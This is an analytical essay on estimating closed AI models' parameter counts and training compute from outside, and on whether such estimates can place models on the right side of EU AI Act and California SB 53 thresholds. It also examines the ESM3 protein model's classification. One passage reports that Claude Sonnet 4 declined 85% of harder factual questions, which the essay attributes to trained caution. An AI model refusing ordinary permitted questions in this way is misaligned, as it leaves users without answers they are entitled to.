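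Their estimates for closed models are hard to believe. They put GPT-5.2 at 74 trillion parameters and the more expensive GPT-5.4 at 11 trillion. GPT-5.4 comes out smaller only because its 2026 release puts it on a different year's curve. GPT-5.2 Pro, at $21 per million input tokens, comes out at about 144,560 trillion parameters. The researchers call that figure likely inaccurate, because no other model in their data cost nearly as much.

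The main problem with estimating a model's size from its price is that price rises much more slowly than size among the fitted models, so a small difference in price implies a huge difference in size. The published estimates imply that size grows with roughly the cube of price on the 2025 curve. On that curve, the o3 price cut would have reduced the model's estimated size more than a hundredfold.

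A model's price and size sometimes move together. SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4 and was OpenAI's first increase in pre-training scale since GPT-4.5. Someone who inferred from the higher price that the model was larger would probably have been right, but they could not have ruled out from the price alone that OpenAI had just raised its profit margin.

### Counting the facts a model knows

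A model's answers provide evidence that does not depend on how the developer runs or prices the model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) starts from the observation that a model may be able to derive the solution to a math problem but must have stored facts such as the year a little-known college opened. Earlier experiments suggest that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter, so the number of obscure facts a model knows should set a minimum for its number of parameters.

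Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, assembled 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Many of the harder ones ask when an institution was founded, or ask for the research field of a minor computer scientist and one paper, colleague or institution connected with that person. He set the levels by testing six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the fourth level, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third does not. He then tested open-weight models of known size and fitted a straight line:

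accuracy = a × log10(parameters) + b

In the current version of the paper, *a* is 0.159, so a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li measures its accuracy and solves the equation for the number of parameters. Scoring five percentage points higher roughly doubles the estimate.

This approach avoids a weakness of inferring compute from ordinary benchmarks, where newer models score higher than older ones of the same size. Li finds that models of a given size have gained about two points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but that the gain on his own questions is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Improved training methods should therefore not make a new model look larger than it is.

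The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread on Twitter. Two researchers, Benjamin and Lawrence, then reran Li's code and published a critique. *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* found that much of the result came from a detail of the scoring.

Li had subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model could average below zero on the hardest levels. The paper stated that he kept these negative averages, but his code raised them to zero. This floor helped small models most, because they tend to make up answers. Models under a billion parameters scored around 0.05 with the floor and around −0.39 without it, while the largest open models fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. Removing the floor made the line much steeper, so a given lead in score corresponded to a much smaller lead in size.

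The critics also removed 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. About a quarter of the questions about researchers used a name that several published computer scientists share. Another question, on which country Cape Simpson is in, accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a cape of that name. With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence took the size of the change as evidence that the method was unreliable for the largest closed models, and didn't offer the new estimate as the true size.

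Li has since revised the paper and thanks the two critics in it. He no longer penalizes wrong answers, so the floor no longer matters, and he has removed 89 faulty questions. He now emphasizes ranges rather than single figures.

| Version | Score for a wrong answer | Questions used | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | −1, with each level's average raised to at least zero | 1,400 | 9.7 trillion |
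| Benjamin and Lawrence | −1, with no floor | 1,269 | 1.5 trillion |
| Li, revised version | 0 | 1,311 | 4.7 trillion (90% range 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) |

The revised range is wide enough to include both earlier estimates. Fit to the models of known size doesn't settle which scoring rule to use, because Li reports that different penalties barely change the fit among open models but move the estimates for closed ones by a factor of two or three. Little data constrains the line at the top, where the calibration set has only models of about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion parameters, and Li extends the line well past both to estimate the size of GPT-5.5.

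Li tested the method by leaving each open model out of the fit and then estimating its size. 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of three. The worst estimate was 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's modified version of Llama, which has 70 billion.

Li scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a cautious model looks smaller than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions at the fifth level, compared with 15% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 4's overall score was 21.5 points lower, which on Li's line corresponds to a model less than a twentieth of the size. A much more likely explanation is that Anthropic had trained it to be more cautious. Because refusals lower the score, Li treats his size estimates for such models as minimums.

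Letting a model reason before it answers can instead raise the estimate. Reasoning added only 2.3 points to the score on average, but it added 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the calibration set. A 17.3-point gain is enough to multiply the estimated parameter count by about twelve, even though the actual count is unchanged.

The central idea has held up better than the figures for closed models. Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed that among open models, knowledge of obscure facts rises steadily with size and depends more on total parameters than on active ones. This makes sense if a mixture-of-experts model stores facts throughout its parameters, including the inactive ones. But it makes compute harder to estimate from a model's knowledge, because the counting formula uses the number of active parameters.

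Li's questions may also help decide when two products legally count as one model. He compares the wrong answers that two models give to the same obscure questions. Independently trained models almost never make the same mistake, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so in 56% of the cases where both were wrong. Li takes a rate above 30% as a sign that two products have the same parameters, and a rate below 10% as a sign that they were trained separately. By this test, GPT-5.1 came from a new training run rather than from refining GPT-5.

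However, the samples are too small to rely on. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave the same wrong answer in about 3 of 33 cases, just under the 10% line, and one more match would have put them in the group Li regards as related. Benjamin and Lawrence did not check this part of the paper in detail. They expected comparisons between models from the same company to be more reliable than comparisons across companies, because models from the same company answer in a similar style.

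### Minimum sizes from famous texts

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) tries to estimate only a model's minimum size. Almost every developer trains on works such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and larger models memorize them more exactly. Nikolić gave models fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 well-known texts, asked for the next word, and measured accuracy separately for each text and fragment length.

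He then derived a minimum size in two ways. First, he combined all of a model's accuracy figures into one index and fitted a curve relating that index to size across 19 dense open models, which use all their parameters for every token. When he left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size, so he halved the unknown model's estimate to get a cautious minimum. Second, he looked for the largest dense model that the unknown model beat by a statistically significant margin. He used the higher of the two results.

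Nikolić tested this on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, and the minimum was below the true size in every case. But it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, with no pattern that would let an analyst correct for the gap. Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't appear larger than its total size, yet his method initially put WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion parameters, at 302 billion. The minimum of 151 billion was below the true size only because the method halves its initial estimate as a safety margin.

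Among closed models, he finds at least 111 billion parameters for GPT-4o and at least 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison with known models can't give a figure above 405 billion, the size of the largest dense model he had. He also had to leave out models whose reasoning he could not switch off, such as OpenAI's o-series, because they could work out the next word instead of remembering it. A model would also look smaller if its developer had trained it not to reproduce famous books, perhaps for copyright reasons.

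For GPT-4o, the methods agree fairly well. Erdil's range is 100 to 400 billion parameters, and Nikolić's minimum is just inside it. Li's revised line turns GPT-4o's score into roughly 390 billion. For newer models, the estimates from price are much higher than the others:

| Model | From price, Premoli and colleagues | From obscure facts, Li | Minimum from famous texts, Nikolić |
|---|---|---|---|
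| GPT-5.4 | 11.5 trillion (3.5 to 37.6) | 1.1 trillion (0.3 to 3.4) | 0.11 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 trillion (5.1 to 54.1) | 0.8 trillion (0.2 to 2.5) | 0.41 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.9 trillion (14.0 to 150.0) | 1.6 trillion (0.5 to 5.1) | 0.43 trillion |

The ranges from price and from obscure facts don't overlap for any of the three. Li's method has the better record on models of known size, and his estimates are consistent with Nikolić's minimums, so the price-based estimates are probably the ones to discard. The minimums can also narrow Li's ranges, which would put Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, between about 0.4 and 2.5 trillion parameters.

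### From size to training compute

None of these figures is yet an estimate of training compute, because the number of training tokens is still missing. Suppose that GPT-4o has 200 billion active parameters, within a factor of two, and that OpenAI trained it on between 10 and 40 trillion tokens. This is a reasonable assumption, given the roughly 15 trillion that Meta and DeepSeek reported for models from the same year. The low and high ends are:

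6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The high end is sixteen times the low end, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 lies between them.

The calculation may also overstate the training compute, because Erdil's 200 billion is the total number of parameters. If GPT-4o were a mixture-of-experts model with the same share of active parameters as DeepSeek-V3, about 5.5%, it would use only about 11 billion per token. The range would then be 3.3 × 10^23 to 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, entirely below the threshold. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o as above the threshold, but bases this on the model's test scores.

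Some analysts estimate the missing token count from the model's size. Thompson, who publishes a table covering many models, starts each such estimate from the parameter count and an assumed number of tokens per parameter. This magnifies errors, because if tokens rise in proportion to parameters, compute rises with the square of the parameter count. A twofold error in size then becomes a fourfold error in compute. Thompson also cites Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters as an outside check on his own figure for o1, although Erdil's estimate was for GPT-4o.

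Analysts can't assume a standard number of training tokens per parameter. Erdil explains that a developer that expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model on more data, since smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3 70B took more compute to train than Llama 2 70B, though they are the same size. Developers also train small models on text generated by larger ones, which can add to the compute that the law counts. A cheap, fast model can therefore have taken more compute to train than a slow, expensive one.

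The calculation also misses post-training, which changes a model's parameters without adding to their number and so cannot show up in an estimate of its size. OpenAI and Nvidia described GPT-5.5 as trained on a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. According to SemiAnalysis, this referred only to reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, and even that did not reach the advertised scale.

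Size can still settle cases far from the threshold. With 10 to 40 trillion training tokens, pre-training compute is above 10^25 FLOP for any model with more than about 170 billion active parameters and below it for any model with fewer than about 40 billion. A very low price together with high speed could be decent evidence that a model is small enough to fall below the threshold, as long as its post-training used little compute.

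The largest models are harder to classify because Li's method estimates total parameters, while training compute depends on active parameters. His revised range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion total parameters. If GPT-5.5 has the same share of active parameters as DeepSeek-V3, the same assumption about tokens gives a training compute of 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. This range includes both the European and the Californian thresholds.

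## How often would such estimates put a model on the wrong side of a legal line?

An estimate of training compute can be badly wrong and still classify a model correctly. If a model used 10^24 FLOP and an analyst's estimate is five times too high, both figures are below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But if the model used 8 × 10^24, an estimate only 30% too high wrongly puts it above the threshold. The rate of wrong classifications therefore depends on both the size of the errors and how close models are to the threshold.

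### Epoch AI's test on models with known compute

The most direct evidence is Epoch AI's test of benchmark imputation, the method that infers compute from test scores. Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data behind its curves, then estimated their compute from their scores alone. It removed most models one at a time, but removed the Llama 3 family together, which is a stricter test because the curves then include no closely related models. Judging by their compute, the three Llama 3 entries are the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

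| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error | Side of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high | Correct |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high | Correct |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high | Wrong |
| Llama 3 405B, alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low | Correct |
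| Llama 3 8B, with family | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low | Correct |
| Llama 3 70B, with family | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high | Wrong |
| Llama 3 405B, with family | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high | Correct |

The estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Two of the seven fall on the wrong side of the threshold, and both are false inclusions, which place a model in a legal category it doesn't belong to. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, but the model was so far below the threshold that an estimate 4.6 times too high still classified it correctly. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was off by less than a factor of two and put it in the wrong tier. The two misclassified models were also the only ones whose true compute was within a factor of two of the threshold.

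The error rate of two in seven is too imprecise to use. With so few results, and one model counted twice, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 70%. The test also had no model just above the threshold, so it could hardly have produced a false exclusion, where an analyst leaves a model out of a category it belongs to. Every model tested was well below California's threshold of 10^26, so the test provides little evidence about errors there.

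Five of the seven estimates were too high, as expected if training methods keep improving. The bias could be larger for newer models.

### From an error band to a probability

Epoch AI labels each estimate in its wider database "confident", "likely" or "speculative", based on its judgment of how uncertain each input is. It intends that 90% of the time, the true value will be within a factor of 3 of a confident estimate, 10 of a likely one, and 31 of a speculative one. An estimate counts as confident if the developer reported the figures directly, or if the analyst only had to assume a typical chip utilization. Further ambiguity, such as an unreported number format, can lower the label to "likely". Speculative estimates depend almost entirely on plausible ranges for facts that the developer never published.

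These bands can be turned into a chance that a model is over a threshold. Suppose that errors are log-normal, so that an estimate is as likely to be twice the true value as half of it, and larger errors in either direction become steadily rarer. Then:

chance of being over = Φ(1.645 × ln(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ ln(band))

Here the band is 3, 10 or 31, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its center. The formula uses 1.645 because 90% of a bell curve lies within that many standard deviations of the center. For an estimate of 2 × 10^25 with a band of 10, the expression in brackets is 1.645 × 0.693 ÷ 2.303 ≈ 0.495, and Φ(0.495) is about 69%.

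| True value within a factor of | Chance that a model estimated at 2 × 10^25 is over 10^25 | Estimate needed to be 95% sure it is over | Estimate needed to be 95% sure it is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 69% | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 31 | 63% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^23 |

The last two columns follow directly from the 90% band, which leaves a 5% chance that the true value is below its lower end. An analyst is therefore 95% sure that a model is over the threshold when the lower end of the band just reaches the threshold. A speculative estimate has to be 31 times the threshold for that to happen.

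The calculation assumes that the estimates are not biased in either direction, which may make imputation look more accurate than it is. It also uses no prior, so it ignores what the analyst already knew about models in general. Smaller models are much more common than larger ones. Epoch AI counts 324 models above 10^23 FLOP and 33 above 10^25, which implies that each tenfold increase in compute reduces the number to about a third. An estimate of 2 × 10^25 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. If the number of models falls at the same rate across the whole range, the chances in the table drop from 85%, 69% and 63% to about 76%, 42% and 24%.

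That prior would be wrong for the flagship model of a company with 100,000 leading chips, because the analyst has good reason to expect a large training run. Epoch AI's analysts may also have allowed for such things already, and adjusting again would then count them twice. But the size of the change suggests that for weak estimates, background knowledge about the developer matters at least as much as the estimate itself.

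The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many models on Epoch AI's list of 33 are really over 10^25. The list gives compute figures for 25 of them and labels these "high-precision", "low-precision" or "speculative". If these labels correspond to the bands of 3, 10 and 31, adding up each model's chance of being over the threshold, without any prior, gives about 19 models. An analyst who treated all 25 as over it would be wrong about roughly six, or one in four. Only four of the 25 pass the 95% test: Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Grok-3 and, narrowly, Grok-2.

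These error bands are probably too wide for some entries. The tightest band, a factor of 3, covers everything from a developer's own published total to a hardware estimate with an assumed utilization. That is far too wide for a model such as Nemotron-4 340B, where Epoch AI could work from parameters and training data. The labels are also inconsistent, since the documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate but the list calls it low-precision. This changes the result only slightly, as GPT-4's chance of being over the line is 64% with one label and 70% with the other.

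### How precise the developer has to be

The European Commission holds providers to a much tighter standard. A provider may use any method that, in its best judgment, gives an estimate accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It must also document its assumptions and uncertainties.

Even with this precision, some models could fall on either side of the line. A provider that reports 10^25 FLOP may have used anything from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. A provider that used 1.2 × 10^25 could estimate 9.5 × 10^24 in good faith and conclude that it had nothing to notify. Six of the 25 models with figures on Epoch AI's list have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so even a precise outside estimate might not show which side they are on.

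The 30% margin is roughly the error to expect from the counting formula when an analyst knows both inputs exactly. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions from training AI models, reports that the 6 in the formula typically ranges from 5 to 8. The true figure could therefore be about 17% lower or 33% higher than the usual result. The hardware method has a wider range of error if utilization is unreported and the analyst has to guess it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts utilization in language model training between 20% and 60%, so estimates could differ threefold depending on the value the analyst picks.

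*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two models of that name, shows how much a developer's own records can improve a compute estimate. It applies the Commission's hardware formula to each stage of training separately. Measured utilization was 85% in the stage that continued pre-training on long texts, compared with the 30% that an outsider might assume. The total for the larger model is 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times the result of assuming 30% throughout.

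This makes no difference to the systemic-risk tier. If the chips had run at full speed throughout, the total would have been 7.1 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the threshold. But it could matter at the Commission's 10^23 mark for general-purpose models. The smaller Thomson model took 35,000 chip-hours and about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. With utilization of 30%, the same chip-hours give only 8.5 × 10^22, which is below the mark. (The developer seems to have started from existing models, so the rule on modified models may decide its actual status.)

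### What the law counts

An analyst can estimate a training run's compute perfectly and still get the legal total wrong, because that total may include compute the analyst left out. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention synthetic data.

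| Compute used for | EU, for 10^25 | SB 53, for 10^26 | Epoch AI's main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | In a separate column |
| An existing model used as the starting point | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating non-public artificial data | Counts, even for discarded data | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
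| Generating publicly accessible artificial data | Does not count | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Training a separate reward or teacher model | Does not count | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Does not count | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |

Artificial data can make the largest difference. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute used to generate all 100 is counted. Generating a token takes a forward pass but no backward pass, so the 6 in the counting formula becomes a 2.

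Suppose that a developer trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. One trillion of those tokens come from a private model with 400 billion active parameters, and the developer keeps one token in ten, so the larger model has to generate 10 trillion:

training: 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

generating data: 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

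The legal total is 1.07 × 10^25, just over the threshold. An outsider who knew the exact parameter and token counts would get 2.7 × 10^24 from the counting formula and feel fairly confident that the model was below the threshold. The outsider couldn't tell from the finished model how much text the developer had discarded.

The amount of compute used for post-training varies a great deal. Erben and colleagues calculate that one post-training stage of Tülu 405B, a modified version of Llama 3.1, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what the original model took. But they also cite an estimate that post-training accounted for about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. With that share, any model with more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training is over the European threshold.

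This also means that one of the two errors in Epoch AI's test may not be an error. The "true" figure for Qwen-2.5 72B, 7.9 × 10^24, probably leaves out fine-tuning. If fine-tuning and private artificial data added 27%, the model would be over 10^25 by the Commission's count, and the estimate that seemed to misclassify it would have classified it correctly.

Experts disagree about some of these rules. Erben and colleagues thought that artificial data should not count in principle, because a developer can reuse it to train other models and auditors can't easily tell where it came from. They acknowledged that a recital in the AI Act lists it for inclusion, and the Commission included it. For a model assembled from several trained models, the experts proposed counting only the largest component's compute by default, while the Commission adds up the compute behind all the combined weights. If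 a developer combined ten models that each took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the experts' rule and 3 × 10^25 FLOP by the Commission's.

SB 53 is less clear about which compute counts. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private data is over 10^26 only if the compute used to generate the data counts. The statute lists what the total "shall include" but doesn't clearly exclude anything else. It requires California's Department of Technology to consider, in yearly recommendations due from January 2027, whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

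### Easy cases and hard cases

Most of the largest models are easy to classify under the European rule. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold. Even with a speculative error band, the chance that Grok 4 exceeds the threshold is about 97%. Vladimir Nesov's revised estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series is 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which gives a chance of about 92% if the estimate is right to within a factor of ten.

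These estimates are much less useful in California. By Nesov's figure, the Claude models have only about a 40% chance of being over 10^26. Errors about single models matter somewhat less under SB 53, because a developer is covered if any one of its models is over the threshold. If a developer has three models, each with an independent 50% chance, the chance that at least one is over is 88%. But an analyst who has misjudged how efficiently a company trains will probably make the same mistake about all its models, so the real figure is lower.

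The number of hard cases will probably grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 in April 2025 and two were above 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). Subtracting one median from the other leaves about 84 models between the two thresholds, three times as many as in 2025. An analyst with an error factor of ten could not be 95% sure that any particular one of these was over the European threshold.

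Erben and colleagues recommended raising that threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They thought a compute threshold worked best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Raising the threshold would shorten the list of covered models but make outside classification harder, because the models near 10^26 are mostly closed ones from leading companies, for which outsiders have the weakest evidence. Outsiders could easily tell that a model such as Llama 3.1 405B, whose inputs Meta published, falls below the new threshold.

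### What each kind of error costs

An outsider's mistake doesn't create or remove any legal duty. The harm comes from how people use the estimate, and it differs depending on whether the estimate wrongly counts a model as covered by the law or wrongly leaves it out.

Most writing on the drawbacks of covering too many models is about where legislators set the threshold, but acting on a mistaken estimate creates similar burdens. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a threshold below the frontier the most cautious choice but says it may create unnecessary regulatory burdens. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns that regulators who underestimate how many models they will cover may lack the staff to apply their own rules. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

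The difference between the tiers is larger for open-source models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from several documentation duties, but not if the model presents systemic risk. A business that wrongly believes an open model is in the stricter tier may demand documents that the provider never had to write, or avoid the model.

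False inclusion can also lead to too little compliance. A company that modifies a model it wrongly believes to be in the systemic-risk tier may apply that tier's fallback limit on further training, which is a hundred times too high for the model, and so conclude that it has no duties.

Wrongly placing a model below the threshold is harder to notice than wrongly placing it above, which the provider can dispute with its own figures. If everyone assumes that a model is below the threshold, nobody asks why its provider hasn't assessed its risks or reported incidents, and people may discover the mistake only after something goes wrong.

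Enforcement has begun, and the Commission can now fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025). Publicly claiming that a company failed to notify the Commission is therefore a serious accusation, even though the regulator would have to establish the facts for itself.

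How sure an analyst needs to be depends on which error would be worse. Acting on an estimate makes sense when the chance that the model is covered, multiplied by the harm of missing it, is greater than the chance that it isn't, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm. Suppose a campaign group is deciding whether to ask a company about its compute, and considers missing a covered model four times as bad as asking about one that isn't covered. It should ask whenever the chance that the model is covered is above 20%. If its estimates are accurate to within a factor of ten, that means asking about any model it estimates used more than roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

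Erben and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores similarly, to find models that may have passed the threshold without notification and to decide which to investigate. A journalist who wants to report that a company broke the law by failing to notify needs to be much surer. If the standard is 95% certainty and the error factor is still ten, the estimate has to be at least 10^26 FLOP, more than thirty times the figure that justified asking the question.

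## Can outsiders settle the legal questions that are not about compute?

Classification under the AI Act depends on more than training compute. A model must also be general-purpose, and its provider must have placed it on the EU market. The number of users can help the Commission justify designating a model below the compute threshold. An open-source licence can exempt a provider from some duties, and a company that adapts someone else's model can take on duties of its own.

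Outsiders sometimes cannot settle these questions, for one of two reasons. They may lack a fact, such as how many European businesses use a model, which the developer could resolve by publishing it. In other cases the facts are public but nobody knows how the law applies to them, and only the Commission, and ultimately the Court of Justice, can decide. An analyst who confuses the two may blame a company's secrecy for a gap in the law, or spend weeks estimating a number that would not settle the legal question.

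### Generality

It is easy to judge whether an ordinary chatbot is general-purpose, because anyone can ask it to translate a letter, write a program and summarize a contract. Specialized models are harder to judge. The Commission accepts in its guidelines, as quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, that it is "not feasible to provide a precise list of capabilities" that would make a model general-purpose. It therefore relies on an indicative test of 10^23 FLOP and an ability to generate language, images or video.

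In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (May 2026), Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues used only public documents to apply the Act and the guidelines to ESM3, a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. They think the developer should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse. The Act requires this only for models in the systemic-risk tier, and they conclude that the duty does not currently apply to ESM3.

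Their argument starts with the Act's definition, which requires that other companies can build the model into their own products. ESM3 plainly meets that requirement. It is less clear whether ESM3 has "significant generality" and can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, support both answers. Under Recital 98, a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision, meaning without human labels. The smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. But the examples in Recital 99 are models that handle text, audio, images or video. The Act does not settle whether many different tasks within one scientific field are enough.

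The guidelines are much less favorable to including ESM3. They single out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and they list models of chess, weather and physical systems as examples that are not general-purpose. ESM3 produces proteins, so if "language" means human language, it isn't a general-purpose model. The Commission then can't designate it as a systemic-risk model either, because only general-purpose models qualify. This is a strange result, since Annex XIII, the Act's list of designation criteria, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output to consider.

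This reading of the guidelines seems right, but Qureshi and colleagues overstate the support for it when they write that ESM3 takes no human-language input at any stage. Users can prompt the model with keywords that describe what a protein should do. That probably doesn't change the answer, since responding to keywords is very different from using language to communicate and reason.

### The compute figure for ESM3

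The paper's compute figure has a more serious problem. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the open version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, on 771 billion tokens, and write that even the smallest version exceeds 10^23 by an order of magnitude. The counting formula gives a very different result:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

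This is about 165 times less, far too large a gap to put down to the formula's approximations.

The figure belongs to a different model. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, the paper that introduced ESM3, give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for ESM3 "at its largest scale", with 98 billion parameters. The developer's announcement, EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, pairs the same compute with the same size. The supplement to the journal version, which Hayes (2025) published under the same title, lists each model separately:

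| Version | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1.4 billion | About 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 37 times below | Free download |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | About 550 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 | 4 times below | API |
| Large | 98.5 billion | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times above | API |

Qureshi and colleagues' figure for the open model is therefore about 400 times too high. The quick check above was also off by a factor of 2.4, because 771 billion is the number of unique tokens in the whole data set. EvolutionaryScale trained the small model on less than half that many tokens and went through the data more than twice on average for the large one. An outsider who used the formula would have caught the 400-fold error at once but would still have needed the supplement to get the right number.

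Correcting the figure strengthens the paper's conclusion about the open model, which now fails both parts of the Commission's test instead of one. Recital 98 is also weaker support for classifying the model as general-purpose than it seemed, because it requires a large amount of training data as well as a billion parameters. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP corresponds to about 12 trillion tokens, nearly forty times what EvolutionaryScale used.

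The 10^23 compute threshold is a bigger problem for the proposed remedies. One remedy is for the Commission to drop the language requirement from its guidelines. If the threshold stayed, this would bring in only the large model, which EvolutionaryScale offers through an API with safety filters. It would miss the open model, which Qureshi and colleagues chose because a malicious user could run it most easily. They also suggest a test of generality within a single field, but this would help only if the Commission lowered the threshold or waived it for single-field models.

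They prefer to combine new guidelines with a direct decision in which the Commission reads "generality" broadly and then designates ESM3 as a systemic-risk model. The Commission could still do this, since the 10^23 figure is only indicative and designation doesn't depend on compute alone. But it would have to explain why a model with less than 3% of the indicative compute is general-purpose. It would also have to show high-impact capabilities, but EvolutionaryScale filtered the open model's training data to reduce the risk of misuse. Hayes reports that the filtering reduced the quality of the model's predictions about viral proteins to that of a very simple baseline.

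Two further remedies don't depend on the compute figure. Parliament and the member states could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate any model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII, whether or not it is general-purpose. The EU could also add such models to its export controls, though those controls wouldn't cover misuse inside the EU.

A 2023 White House executive order, since revoked, avoided having to define generality. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, it required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10^23 operations. Anyone could tell from the developer's table that this rule covered the large ESM3 model but not the other two. Under the AI Act, the large model's status is still open to argument, even though its size, training data and compute are public.

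### Reach

Two of the designation criteria in Annex XIII concern how widely people use a model. Under point (f), the Commission considers whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, and presumes that it does once at least 10,000 registered business users based in the EU have been given access. Point (g) adds the number of registered end-users but sets no threshold.

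Passing 10,000 business users meets one criterion for designating a model as posing systemic risk. It does not put the model in that tier automatically, and the Commission may never decide whether to designate it. It is also unclear whether reach alone could be enough. Recital 111 treats reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities. So proving that a weak model had millions of European users would not show that the Commission could designate it for its reach alone.

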